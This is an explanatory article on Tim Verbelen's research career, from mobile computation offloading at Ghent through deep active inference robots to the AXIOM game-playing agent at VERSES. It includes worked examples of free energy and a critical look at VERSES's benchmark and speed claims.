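# Tim Verbelen: from Ghent University and imec to VERSES AI

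## How did a researcher in mobile computing come to active inference?

Tim Verbelen is a Belgian computer scientist who builds robots and software agents using active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as probabilistic inference. He started in mobile computing, with a 2013 doctorate from Ghent University on moving heavy computation off mobile phones. For some years afterwards he worked on neural networks for small devices and on robots that learned from reward.

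He finished his master's degree in 2009 and joined Ghent's Department of Information Technology that August. The entry *Tim Verbelen* on researchportal.be, a register of Flemish research, gives 31 January 2023 as the end of his membership. After his doctorate he was a postdoctoral researcher at imec, a Belgian research centre for nanoelectronics and digital technology. He then moved to VERSES AI, a listed company in Vancouver, where he became director of the Intelligent Systems Lab, according to the biography that accompanied his talk *Active Inference for Adaptive Robots* (2025).

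### Moving work off the phone

The phones of 2012 were too slow for augmented reality, which draws three-dimensional objects over a live camera picture. To keep the objects in place, the software has to work out the camera's position for every frame, and a smooth picture needs 20 to 30 frames a second. Verbelen, Simoens and colleagues (2012) reported in *Adaptive Deployment and Configuration for Mobile Augmented Reality in the Cloudlet* that even high-end phones were an order of magnitude slower than desktop computers, because they had limited batteries, small cases and no fan. A distant data centre had enough computing power, but sending data there and back over the internet took too long, and the delay varied unpredictably.

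As a doctoral student under Bart Dhoedt and Filip De Turck, Verbelen developed AIOLOS, a framework that decided while an application was running which of its tasks to send to a server. *Augmenting mobile phone capabilities by adaptive offloading* describes how it decided. AIOLOS ran on the phone and kept a history of every task. Once it had found a server, it used the history to estimate how long the next task would take on the phone and on the server, and it sent the task only if the server would be faster. Sending a task takes time because the phone must first transmit the data, such as a photograph to be edited. In an Android image editor, AIOLOS ran tasks almost three times as fast as the phone alone when the network responded quickly. The gain shrank on slower networks, but AIOLOS still beat a policy of sending everything.

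As the title of his thesis, *Adaptive offloading and configuration of resource intensive mobile applications*, suggests, the software could offload work and also change an application's settings, for instance to track fewer points in the camera image. Verbelen used both methods in his version of the "cloudlet". The computer scientist Mahadev Satyanarayanan had proposed cloudlets as well-equipped computers close to the wireless access point, on which a phone could start a complete virtual machine. In *Cloudlets*, Verbelen, Simoens and colleagues instead moved individual components of an application and let any device on the local network join in, such as a laptop at home or other passengers' machines in a railway carriage. A developer declared a time limit for each component. When a component exceeded its limit, the monitoring software alerted an agent on the strongest machine in the group,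 and the agent could then rearrange the components.

Their augmented reality test shows why the choice of component matters. On an LG Optimus 2x phone with everything running locally, tracking one full-size frame took 64 milliseconds, and the target was under 50. When the team moved two slow background jobs, mapping the scene and recognising objects, to a laptop, tracking dropped to 34 milliseconds. When they moved the tracker as well, the time rose to 378 milliseconds because every raw frame now had to cross the Wi-Fi link. The team had fixed these arrangements by hand, and the prototype's central agent could so far carry out only predefined actions, so the figures do not yet show that the software could find the right placement by itself.

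### Neural networks on small devices, then robots

De Coninck, Verbelen and colleagues soon used AIOLOS to run neural networks. *DIANNE* (2015) presents a framework, built on AIOLOS, that splits a network into modules and runs them on different machines. The framework was meant for the sensors and small computers of the "Internet of Things", whose data may be too bulky or too private to stream to a data centre. In one test, they moved the first five of the eight layers of OverFeat, an image classifier, from a laptop to a Jetson TK1, a small board with a graphics processor. The board had too little memory for the whole network, but the two machines together classified an image far faster than the laptop alone.

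Verbelen's institutions also changed in these years. His research group, IBCN, combined with the groups DSLab and MOSAIC to form IDLab, a joint laboratory of the universities of Ghent and Antwerp (researchportal.be, *Internet Data Lab (IDLab)*). The research centre iMinds, which was listed alongside Ghent University on the group's papers, merged into imec in September 2016 (imec, 2016).

By 2017 he and his colleagues were using DIANNE to train a robot. *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues, 2017) describes their attempt to teach a wheeled robot with an arm to drive up to a soda can and grip it. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward, which the researchers had to define, was zero when the can lay exactly where the gripper could reach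 it, fell towards −1 with distance, and was −1 for any collision. One laser scanner sat on the robot and two more stood in corners of the arena, connected by Wi-Fi, so unreliable links were again a problem. A network trained with all three scanners did worse than random driving when the remote two dropped out. After further training with scanners missing at random, it did as well as a network built for the single scanner.

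The soda-can robot's network only estimated how much reward each action would bring; the robot had no model of what its actions would lead to. *Robot navigation using a variational dynamics model for state estimation and robust control* (2018), which researchportal.be lists among Verbelen's publications, added prediction. The team jointly trained a "prior", which forecasts the robot's next state, and a "posterior", which estimates that state with the help of the sensors.

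Verbelen later described what happened next in VERSES's interview *Tim Verbelen*. As a postdoc at Ghent, he was training neural networks to predict the future and to compress the world into a "latent state", a short list of numbers. This worked, but he and his colleagues then had to train a reinforcement learning algorithm on that list. He came across a talk by Karl Friston, the British neuroscientist who developed active inference, on minimising prediction error, or free energy. Verbelen calls it an epiphany. The group had been puzzling over how to connect prediction error to a reward signal, and he concluded that they had been right to minimise prediction error and needed no such connection: "You just need the free energy as the thing you minimize." He gives no date for the talk, but it must have been before April 2019, when he and four colleagues published a paper on active inference,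 and the two-stage training he describes resembles the navigation work of 2018 more than the soda-can robot.

### What free energy measures

An active inference agent has a generative model, a joint probability $p(o,s)$ of observations $o$, such as a camera image, and hidden states $s$, such as the place where the robot is standing. The agent receives $o$ and never $s$. It therefore maintains a distribution $q(s)$ over the hidden states, which the literature calls its belief, and adjusts this belief to lower the variational free energy:

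$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ means an average over $q$. Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, the April 2019 paper, rewrite the same quantity in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the correct Bayesian answer and is never negative. The other term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise, which is larger when the model gives the observation a lower probability. So $F$ is never smaller than the surprise, and equals it when the belief is exactly right.

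Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to be in an aisle or at a loading dock. Its camera then shows shelves, which it would see with probability 0.9 in the aisle and 0.1 at the dock. The overall probability of seeing shelves was 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69. If the robot keeps its belief at fifty-fifty, the free energy $F$ is 1.20. If it raises its belief that it is in the aisle to 0.9, $F$ falls to 0.69, the lowest it can go unless the model changes.

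Learning changes the model. Çatal and colleagues trained neural networks to lower $F$ over recorded sequences, and they point out that this is the usual objective of a variational autoencoder, a standard kind of network that compresses and reconstructs data. So Verbelen was right that his predictive network was already doing half of what Friston described.

The other half is action. $F$ scores beliefs about observations that have already arrived, and a plan has to be judged by observations that have not. For this, active inference uses the expected free energy $G$ of a plan $\pi$:

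$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p^{*}(o)] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)\big)\big]$$

Here $p^{*}(o)$ is the prior preferences, a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent is meant to seek. Lower values of $G$ are better. The first term is the negative expected log preference. The second is the negative expected information gain, which is how much the coming observations are expected to shift the agent's beliefs about hidden states.

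Suppose a robot can take two routes to its goal. Route A has an expected log preference of −0.5 and would reveal nothing new, so its $G$ is 0.5. Route B has a lower expected log preference, −0.8, but would show the robot whether a door is open, which the robot considers as likely as not. This information lowers $G$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so route B's $G$ is 0.8 − 0.69 = 0.11, and the robot chooses B for its lower $G$. On the next trip, the robot already knows about the door, so route B's $G$ rises to 0.8 and the robot chooses A.

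The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, so a larger $\gamma$ makes it favour the plan with the lower score more strongly. With $\gamma = 1$, it would choose B on the first trip only about 60 per cent of the time. Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020) used the method on a robot in a warehouse and list a $\gamma$ of 100 in *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation*. With that value, the agent would practically always choose B.

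The Ghent group instead wrote $G$ as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the states a plan is expected to lead to and the states the agent prefers, and ambiguity is how uninformative the observations in those expected states are likely to be. This sum equals the formula above if the agent's preferences are over observations. The Ghent group defined preferences over hidden states, which changes the value of $G$ somewhat but preserves the trade-off between reaching a goal and avoiding uncertainty.

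### Can an agent do without reward?

Verbelen's phrase "just the free energy" covers both $F$ and $G$, but only $G$ includes a goal. $F$ gives a robot no reason to go to the end of an aisle. An agent that only avoided surprise could do well by parking in front of a blank wall, an objection known as the dark room problem. To get from $F$ to $G$, Çatal and colleagues replace the model's probability for future states in the formula with a distribution of preferred states. As they acknowledge in the 2019 paper, "Crucially, we still need to define the preferred states".

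A reward function will do for the purpose. If $r(o)$ is the reward for an observation, one can set

$$p^{*}(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The log preference is then the reward minus $\ln Z$, which is the same for every observation and makes no difference when the agent compares plans of equal length. With nothing left to learn, ranking plans by $G$ is ranking them by expected reward. The translation also works backwards, since the logarithm of any preference distribution can serve as a reward.

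Çatal and colleagues did something close to this on the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which a car cannot reach a hilltop by driving straight at it. The usual reward is +1 at the top and nothing elsewhere. They replaced it with a bell curve of preferred states around the hilltop, and the imagined drives that reached the top had the lowest $G$. They add that finding preferences to match a reward signal is equivalent to learning a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward lies ahead of each state. Learning that function is a large part of the work Verbelen hoped to avoid.

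They also tried the problem without a reward. Someone drove the simulated car up the hill by hand five times, and they used the states along the way as the agent's preferences. This is convenient because giving a demonstration is often easier than writing a reward function. But a person is still telling the agent what to do, and reinforcement learning has a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

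The argument predates Verbelen's part in it. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, published in 2009, Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel also used the mountain car as their example, and held that an agent could learn such behaviour without any notion of reward. Meanwhile, work in reinforcement learning had arrived at similar mathematics through a family of methods called control as inference. These methods add a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is acting optimally, make the probability of "yes" proportional to $e^{r}$, and infer the actions that would make "yes" true. Active inference uses the same exponential, but it writes the goal into the model of the world as something the agent expects to observe, while control as inference keeps the goal outside that model, in the added variable. *On the relationship between active inference and control as inference* appeared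 in 2020 in a proceedings volume that Verbelen co-edited, so the people around him knew well how close the two approaches had come.

Defenders of active inference can concede all this and answer that reward is only half of $G$. The other half is information gain, whereas a plain reinforcement learning agent has to get its exploration from somewhere else. The soda-can robot, for example, explored by taking random actions, all the time at the start of training and one time in ten by the end. It had no way to favor actions that would teach it something. The robot with two routes, by contrast, deliberately takes the detour once and then stops taking it.

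This is a good reply, but it proves less than it may seem to. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added curiosity bonuses to their rewards, and Çatal and colleagues note the resemblance to earlier work on artificial curiosity. The designer of an active inference agent also still decides how curious it is, though the choice is less visible. If the designer triples every log preference in the example, route A scores 1.5 and route B scores 1.71, so the robot takes route A and never looks at the door. Route B also gets its 0.69 for information even if the door leads nowhere the robot will ever need to go, while a reward-maximising planner that kept track of its own uncertainty would make the detour only if the knowledge increased its later reward. Which kind of agent one wants probably depends on how well one can foresee what it will need to know.

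The second training that had bothered Verbelen became optional. With a trained model, the 2019 agent could simulate many random sequences of actions, compute $G$ for each, and carry out the first action of the best one. Çatal and colleagues found this sampling cumbersome, so they also trained a second network, the "habit" network, to go straight from states to actions. It learned by minimising $G$, whereas a reinforcement learner would maximise reward.

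The team still had to supply the preferences. For the warehouse robot of 2020, they again did this by demonstration, using the states the robot passed through while driving down the middle of an aisle. This was enough for that task, but they wrote that defining the preferred states for more complex tasks and environments remained an open research challenge.

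## What did Verbelen and his doctoral students build at Ghent?

The warehouse robot came out of the doctoral research of Ozan Çatal, who joined Verbelen's department in July 2018. Toon Van de Maele joined in August 2019, and Pietro Mazzaglia also took a doctorate at Ghent in these years. (The dates are from the researchportal.be entries *Ozan Catal* and *Toon Van de Maele*.) All three worked on deep active inference, in which neural networks learn the generative model from data such as camera images. Earlier researchers had usually written the model by hand, according to another Ghent paper, *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (2020).

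Verbelen supervised all three with Bart Dhoedt, his own former doctoral supervisor. imec's publication records list the two men as advisors of Çatal's thesis, *Deep generative models for navigation using active inference* (2022), and Van de Maele's, *Active Inference for Scene Understanding* (2024). Mazzaglia names the same two supervisors on a personal website. They also supervised a fourth student, Samuel Wauthier, with the Vienna physicist Bram Vanhecke. The title page of Wauthier's dissertation, *Model Reduction in Deep Active Inference* (2025), lists Verbelen at VERSES, so he continued to supervise at least this student for two years after leaving Ghent.

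It is harder to tell how Verbelen and Dhoedt divided the work. Dhoedt had been in the department since 1993, and the researchportal.be entry *Bart Dhoedt* includes the Flemish research grant that supported Çatal's work from 2019 to 2022. The fields in that entry include grid computing, optical networks and cloud computing, but nothing on robots or the brain. Verbelen therefore probably brought active inference into the group, which fits his story about the Friston talk. On the students' papers, Verbelen's name usually follows the student's, and Dhoedt's comes last or nearly last.

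### Imagining the next few seconds

A researcher who writes a generative model by hand has to decide in advance what the hidden states are. This is easy for a small grid of squares but very hard for a camera image of a warehouse. Çatal and colleagues instead trained three neural networks together to learn the hidden states.

The first network takes the robot's previous state, its last action and the new camera image, and produces a belief about the current state. This belief consists of 128 numbers, each with its own uncertainty. The second network turns a state back into an image. The third forecasts the next state from the previous state and the action alone. Training lowers the variational free energy, which here combines a penalty for redrawing the image badly with a penalty for any disagreement between the forecast and the belief formed after seeing the image. Once the forecasts are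 good, the third network can keep forecasting without new camera images, and the second can draw what the robot would see.

The robot used these imagined drives to plan. It chose among three policies: go straight, turn left or turn right. For each policy, the networks generated drives of 10, 25 or 55 steps, which at five steps a second is 2, 5 or 11 seconds. Like the 2019 agent, the robot took the first action of the drive with the lowest expected free energy and then planned again.

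To collect training data, the team drove a Kuka Youbot, a small wheeled platform, up and down the aisles of a warehouse laboratory for two hours. They recorded its camera images and speeds and ignored the camera's depth measurements. In each trial they put the robot at a random spot, facing a random direction. It turned, drove down the middle of the aisle, and turned around at the end. When someone pushed it, it went back to the middle.

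Çatal and colleagues believed this was the first use of active inference for navigation by a real robot. The claim is plausible but narrow. A survey of the field a year later, *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021), also listed work on humanoid robots and robot arms, much of it with simple sensor inputs. It had four references under navigation with deep networks. The bigger weakness is that the 2020 paper describes example trials but gives no success rate or comparison with another method. A robot with a laser scanner and ordinary software can also keep to the middle of an aisle. The trial established that a model learned from raw camera images was good enough to steer the robot.

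A robot that can predict eleven seconds ahead still needs a map to cross a building, and it has to build the map while working out its own position on it. Roboticists call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Standard methods assign exact coordinates to features, such as a point where a laser beam bounced back. In the blog post *SLAM as hierarchical active inference*, Verbelen (2021) argues that these methods break down in ordinary buildings, where chairs move, doors open and close, and the light changes. People manage with far cruder measurements because they remember landmarks and turnings. Rats seem to do something similar, with "place cells" that fire at particular spots and other cells that roughly track the position and direction of the head.

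To address this, the group built a model with two levels, described in *Robot navigation as hierarchical active inference* (Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues, 2021). Co-author Adam Safron has also written on how the hippocampus, a region of the brain, might map space. The lower level works much as before, from one camera image to the next, but part of its state now represents the robot's position and orientation. The upper level represents only places and the moves between them. The place predicts what the lower level should find, and the lower level's state is evidence about which place the robot is in. The upper level plans a short, unambiguous route, and the lower level follows it while avoiding surprises, which in practice resembles avoiding obstacles.

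Verbelen acknowledged in his post that the team still trained the networks beforehand on recorded drives, so the robot could only be as good as its recordings. They had also built in the position variable by hand and did not know whether a network would have learned it without that. In theory, the robot should seek out the data it lacks, but he wrote that this was "not straightforward to implement on a real robot". This gap matters because information gain is the best argument against the charge that active inference is reward under another name.

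### Goals without redrawing the picture

Çatal's networks learned by reconstructing whole camera images. In *Contrastive Active Inference* (2021), Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt give two reasons to stop doing this. First, reconstruction takes a big network, and much of its capacity may go to details irrelevant to the task. Second, comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how close a robot is to its goal. If the goal is behind a closed door, a robot standing at the door is one action away from it, but the view of the door and the view of the goal may have almost no pixels in common.

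Their alternative was contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. One network turns an image $o$ into a list of numbers $h(o)$ and another turns a state $s$ into a list $g(s)$ of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score $f(o,s)$ for how well image and state fit. Training then raises the quantity

$$f(o,s) - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j,s)}\Big)$$

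where $o$ is the image that belongs to the state and $o_1,\dots,o_K$ are images that do not. If a state scores 4 with its own image and 0 with all the others, the quantity is 4. If it scores 4 with every image, the quantity is 0, so there is nothing to gain from high scores all round. The wrong images come from other moments of the same episode and from other episodes. In the smallest experiment there were 349 of them for each state. The penalty for disagreement between forecast and belief stays as it was.

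To pursue a goal, the agent replaces $o$ with an image of the goal and looks for actions that lead to states with a high score. It needs much less computation because it never has to draw the future it predicts. The part of the model that links images and states needed 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations than its redrawing counterpart, and the whole agent ran almost four times as fast as active inference with redrawing.

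The team tested the method in simulation against Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that practises inside its own learned world model. They gave all the agents similar networks and the same training routine. The Dreamer agents received the usual reward, while the active inference agents received only a picture of the goal. In a small grid world, active inference with redrawing mostly averaged below 0.4 out of 1. On the larger grid, the contrastive version reached the goal about twice as consistently and came close to Dreamer.

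In the next task, a two-jointed arm had to put its tip inside a sphere, and the redrawing method failed in every run. Most of the picture is background that doesn't change when the arm moves, so a pose far from the goal scored 0.98, while the goal scored 1.00. The contrastive agent learned the task faster than Dreamer did.

The researchers then made the task harder by playing videos behind the arm and varying the colours and the camera angle. Dreamer failed because its network used all its capacity to redraw the videos. Contrastive active inference succeeded, even though its goal picture still had the plain blue background of the original task. The researchers take this as evidence that a contrastive network captures what matters in a scene and can ignore irrelevant detail.

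Mazzaglia and colleagues also tested a contrastive version of Dreamer that used reward, and it coped with the videos too, so the robustness came from contrastive learning. Active inference contributed the ability to work from a goal picture. Their final formula for choosing actions has no explicit term for information gain. It rewards states that match the goal and variety in the actions, and they warn that an agent that has never seen its goal may settle for the most similar state it knows. They proposed adding a separate exploration method later. Their method also brought back the extra training that Verbelen had wanted to get rid of, since a second network learned to estimate the free energy that would follow each state, much as a reinforcement learner estimates future reward.

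The group deliberately borrowed ideas between the free energy principle and reinforcement learning, and continued to work on both. In 2022 Mazzaglia, Verbelen, Çatal and Dhoedt published *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action: A Deep Learning Perspective*, a review that won a best paper award from the journal *Entropy*. The same year they presented a paper on curiosity in which a reinforcement learner receives a bonus for information gain, called "Bayesian surprise".

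*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* followed in 2023, with Sai Rajeswar and Mazzaglia as joint first authors and Verbelen and Dhoedt among the co-authors. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, an agent explores without any reward before learning particular tasks. The paper was selected for a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Verbelen's group continued to work with reward despite his epiphany about free energy.

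### Choosing where to look

A single list of numbers for a whole scene is awkward when a robot has to find one object in that scene. Van de Maele had worked since 2020 on active vision, in which an agent moves its camera to see better. In *Object-Centric Scene Representations using Active Inference* (2023), Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues gave an agent a picture of one object from a certain angle. The agent had to move a camera over a cluttered table until it had the same view.

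Their agent has a separate pair of networks for each kind of object. To train the pair for a mustard bottle, for example, they collected 500 views from all around it, and the networks learned to predict how the bottle would look after the camera moved. The team called these models cortical column networks, after a theory that each column of cells in the brain's cortex learns whole objects. Another network finds the bottle in a full picture, masks out everything else and crops the picture around it.

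Most of the uncertainty is about where the bottle stands. The software uses the bottle's place and size in the picture to estimate its direction and distance. It keeps many guesses about the position at once and reweights them after every picture. If a picture shows an empty corner of the table, the guesses in that corner lose weight.

The agent then chooses its next view in a few steps:

1. It runs the goal picture through the networks to find out which object it needs, from which side and how large.
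2. It draws 5,000 candidate viewpoints, most of them aimed at places where the object is likely to be.
3. It computes the expected free energy of each. A view scores well if it would show the object as in the goal picture, or if it would help to establish where the object is.
4. It moves the camera at most 5 centimetres towards the best one, takes a new picture and starts again.

If the object is hidden behind a cracker box, the agent first looks around, without needing a programmed search. Without a goal picture, only the information term remains. In Van de Maele and colleagues' example, the camera then moved from object to object until it had located them.

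The team simulated a table one metre square with between one and five household items on it. An attempt succeeded if the camera came within 7.5 centimetres and about 29 degrees of the goal view in fewer than 350 steps. The team compared their agent with two others, PoseCNN and LEXA. PoseCNN is a network that estimates an object's position and orientation from a picture. It stopped whenever the target was out of sight, so the team also built a version that searched by information gain. LEXA is a reinforcement learning agent that explores by itself and then practises reaching goal pictures. The team trained LEXA on a single arrangement of five objects and compared all four agents on that arrangement.

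| Agent | Success in 500 varied scenes | Success with 100 goals in one scene |
|---|---|---|
| PoseCNN | 16.2% | 17% |
| PoseCNN with information gain | 28.4% | 30% |
| LEXA | not tested | 11% |
| Van de Maele and colleagues | 69.0% | 62% |

Of the three projects, this one provides the best evidence that information gain is useful. Adding it to PoseCNN, along with the memory for positions that it needs, and changing nothing else raised success by 12 percentage points. The full agent scored another 41 points higher, which the authors credit to the object models. None of the four agents used the object models without information gain, so it is unclear how much information gain contributed to the full agent's 69 per cent. The rivals had some advantages, since PoseCNN could use depth measurements and LEXA trained for about 7 million steps, compared with 2.5 million images for the object models.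 But PoseCNN had learned from an existing dataset, while the object models had trained on simulated views of exactly these five items, which may explain some of the gap.

The main limitation is that there were only five items. Each new kind of object needs its own networks, which would be hard to maintain for hundreds of kinds, and the method has trouble with two bottles of the same kind. Another limitation is that nothing on the table moved. Small differences in training also mattered. The success rate was 84 per cent for a coffee can and 46 per cent for a soup can, probably because the soup can had been smaller in the training pictures.

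The group also applied the idea of modelling objects separately to reinforcement learning. *FOCUS* (2025), by Stefano Ferraro, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, gives an agent an object-centric world model for handling objects and uses those objects to guide its exploration.

### After Ghent

Çatal left the university in September 2022. Çatal and Van de Maele both went on to VERSES, where they wrote more papers. Mazzaglia became a senior machine learning researcher at Qualcomm in Amsterdam after internships there, at Dyson's robot learning laboratory in London and at ServiceNow in Montreal. Mazzaglia's website lists embodied AI, robotics, world models and deep reinforcement learning as interests, but not active inference.

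Researchers have since extended deep active inference from driving down an aisle to handling objects. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a robot arm in front of a dish, a pan and a pot whose lid might be hiding a ball. Çatal's robot had three hand-written policies, whereas Fujii and Murata's system learns a set of longer movements from demonstrations by a human operator and computes the expected free energy of each one. They report high success rates, with the arm switching between pursuing its goal and exploring when it lacked information. They also write that earlier methods required too much computation to run on real robots, and that attempts to reduce the computation often ignored exploration, as contrastive active inference largely had.

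These environments are still small. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) argues for using active inference in robots, but acknowledges at the outset that robots are still far less capable than animals in open-ended surroundings.

Daria de Tinguy continues the navigation work at Ghent, and Verbelen is still a co-author. De Tinguy had already worked with Çatal's two-level model in *Home Run* (2022). *Online Structure Learning and Planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation using Active Inference* (2025, revised April 2026), by de Tinguy, Verbelen and colleagues, presents AIMAPP, a system that maps, localises and plans in unfamiliar places. It needs no prior map or extensive training, so it addresses the dependence on recorded drives that Verbelen had named as a problem in 2021.

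## What did Verbelen do at VERSES, and how did it end?

Around the start of 2023, Verbelen moved from Ghent to VERSES, where Friston was chief scientist. In its interview, VERSES called Verbelen Director of the Intelligent Systems Lab. His profile on Loop, the publisher Frontiers' directory of researchers, lists him as a senior researcher, which may be an earlier post. The web page for his 2025 talk places him at "VERSES Research Lab, Belgium", so he probably worked from Belgium rather than Vancouver or Los Angeles.

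VERSES's main product was Genius, software meant to help businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. Verbelen worked on agents that act in a physical or simulated world, which was closer to his work at Ghent. Besides the two results below, he co-authored VERSES papers on three-dimensional mapping, robot arm control and agents that share their beliefs. He is also one of thirteen inventors on a patent for describing an active inference agent in ordinary language (Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), in *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent using natural language*).

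### A model that grows during the game

Van de Maele's doctoral system needed new networks and hundreds of pictures for every new kind of object. AXIOM, a game-playing agent described by Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), adds new kinds of object to its model while it plays. Verbelen is one of the paper's fourteen authors, and VERSES named Friston as the project's leader, so it is hard to say how much of AXIOM is Verbelen's work.

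AXIOM has no neural networks. It consists of four mixture models, which explain data by sorting them into groups and learning what each group looks like:

- The slot model explains the picture as a set of coloured blobs, one for each object, and assigns every pixel to a blob.
- The identity model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. What AXIOM learns about one object then applies to others of the same type.
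- The transition model keeps a stock of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. Each motion is a linear rule that turns an object's present state into its next one.
- The recurrent model learns when each motion occurs. It takes into account where the object is, what is nearest to it, which action the player chose and whether points followed.

All four models grow in the same way. When a new data point $y$ arrives, AXIOM scores how well each existing group explains it, using the expected log probability. It starts a new group if the best score is below

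$$\tau = \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability density that an empty group would give to $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the model grows. Suppose $p_0(y)$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which makes $\tau$ about −9.2. If the ball keeps flying and the best existing motion scores −5, AXIOM files the movement under that motion and adjusts it slightly. If the ball bounces for the first time and no motion scores above −15, AXIOM adds a new one.

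Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging groups in the recurrent model so that it doesn't end up with a separate rule for every spot where the ball has hit the bottom of the screen. It keeps a merger if that lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about reward and motion. After a few mergers, it can predict that a ball hitting the bottom loses the player a point, even at a new spot. When Heins and colleagues switched merging off, the average score fell from 190 to 45 in the game Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

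To choose an action, AXIOM simulates many sequences of moves and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. One part of that score, the preference term, is the reward the model predicts. AXIOM receives a reward signal at every step, as a reinforcement learner does, although Verbelen had said of that signal, "You don't need that". The other part is information gain, which here means how much the recurrent model would learn from those moves.

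Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten arcade-style games in which an agent gets 10,000 steps to learn each game. They compared it with two reinforcement learning agents, DreamerV3 and BBF. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, is a later version of the Dreamer agent that Mazzaglia had used for comparison at Ghent. BBF learns without a world model. The table shows each agent's total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

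| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 | −43 |

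AXIOM beat DreamerV3 in seven games, four of them by a wide margin, tied in Jump, and lost in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues still write that AXIOM matched or beat its rivals in every game. That claim can be defended for Drive, where DreamerV3's lead is small, but not for Cross, where both rivals did better.

In the last column, AXIOM scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, which is awkward for active inference. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but the one in Cross is not. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity helped AXIOM find rewards sooner in some games, such as Bounce, but in others led it into informative situations where it lost points. 10,000 steps may be too few to win those points back. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from modelling objects and merging rules. Van de Maele's camera experiment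 at Ghent remains better evidence for information gain.

AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. On the same graphics processor, AXIOM took 0.27 to 0.55 seconds for each step of learning and planning, while DreamerV3 took about 1.04 seconds.

### Who designed the games and who checked the scores

In its June 2025 newsletter, VERSES wrote that it had developed Gameworld 10k itself. Its researchers generated the games with help from a large language model. The objects are single-coloured shapes, which suits a model that represents each object as a blob with one colour. VERSES's *Whitepaper* on AXIOM also lists assumptions that the designers built into the agent, such as that objects keep moving in the same direction until they hit something and affect each other only when they are close. The games follow these rules, which DreamerV3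 had to learn from the pixels.

Heins and colleagues give a good reason for making new games. They argue that older benchmarks mix the problem of learning quickly with complicated graphics and long-delayed rewards. It is also fair to give an agent some knowledge at the start. In a conversation with Friston that VERSES quoted in a newsletter, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the company for its willingness to do so. But the experiment compares the agents only in games that fit AXIOM's assumptions. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered those assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft for future work. The headline of VERSES's press release of 2 June 2025 nonetheless called Gameworld 10k an "Atari Challenge".

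In the same release, VERSES said that AXIOM learned 39 times faster than DreamerV3. The figure compares how much graphics processor time each agent needed to reach "competence", a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. To measure this, VERSES let the runs continue beyond 10,000 steps. On average, DreamerV3 took 24,207 steps and 6.23 hours, while AXIOM took 3,175 steps and 0.16 hours.

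VERSES had sent the paper, the mathematics and the code to Soothsayer Analytics, a data science consultancy, for review. *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) reports ten runs of each game with each agent, and the scores closely match the originals. DreamerV3 again won Cross and Drive, and this time it also won Impact, by 204 to 188.

Deshpande and colleagues' timings do not support the factor of 39. Averaged over the games, AXIOM took 0.47 seconds per step and DreamerV3 took 1.03. If AXIOM also needs 7.6 times fewer steps, it is about 16 times faster. To be 39 times faster, it would have to finish a step in 0.18 seconds, but it took 0.30 even in its fastest game. VERSES may have timed a version that simulated fewer plans per step.

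The number of steps an agent needs also depends heavily on the threshold used. Deshpande and colleagues used one that VERSES had defined for all ten games, a reward of −0.0034 per step. They found that AXIOM reached it after an average of 2,063 steps and DreamerV3 after 2,067, excluding two DreamerV3 runs in Jump that never reached it. An agent can pass such a low threshold with a little early luck. They also set a separate threshold for each game, which was much higher in Gold, Fruits and Hunt. In those games, DreamerV3 reached it in only three or four of its ten runs, while AXIOM needed about 1,500 to 2,100 steps on average. So AXIOM learned to play these games well far more reliably, although "39 times faster" describes the difference poorly.

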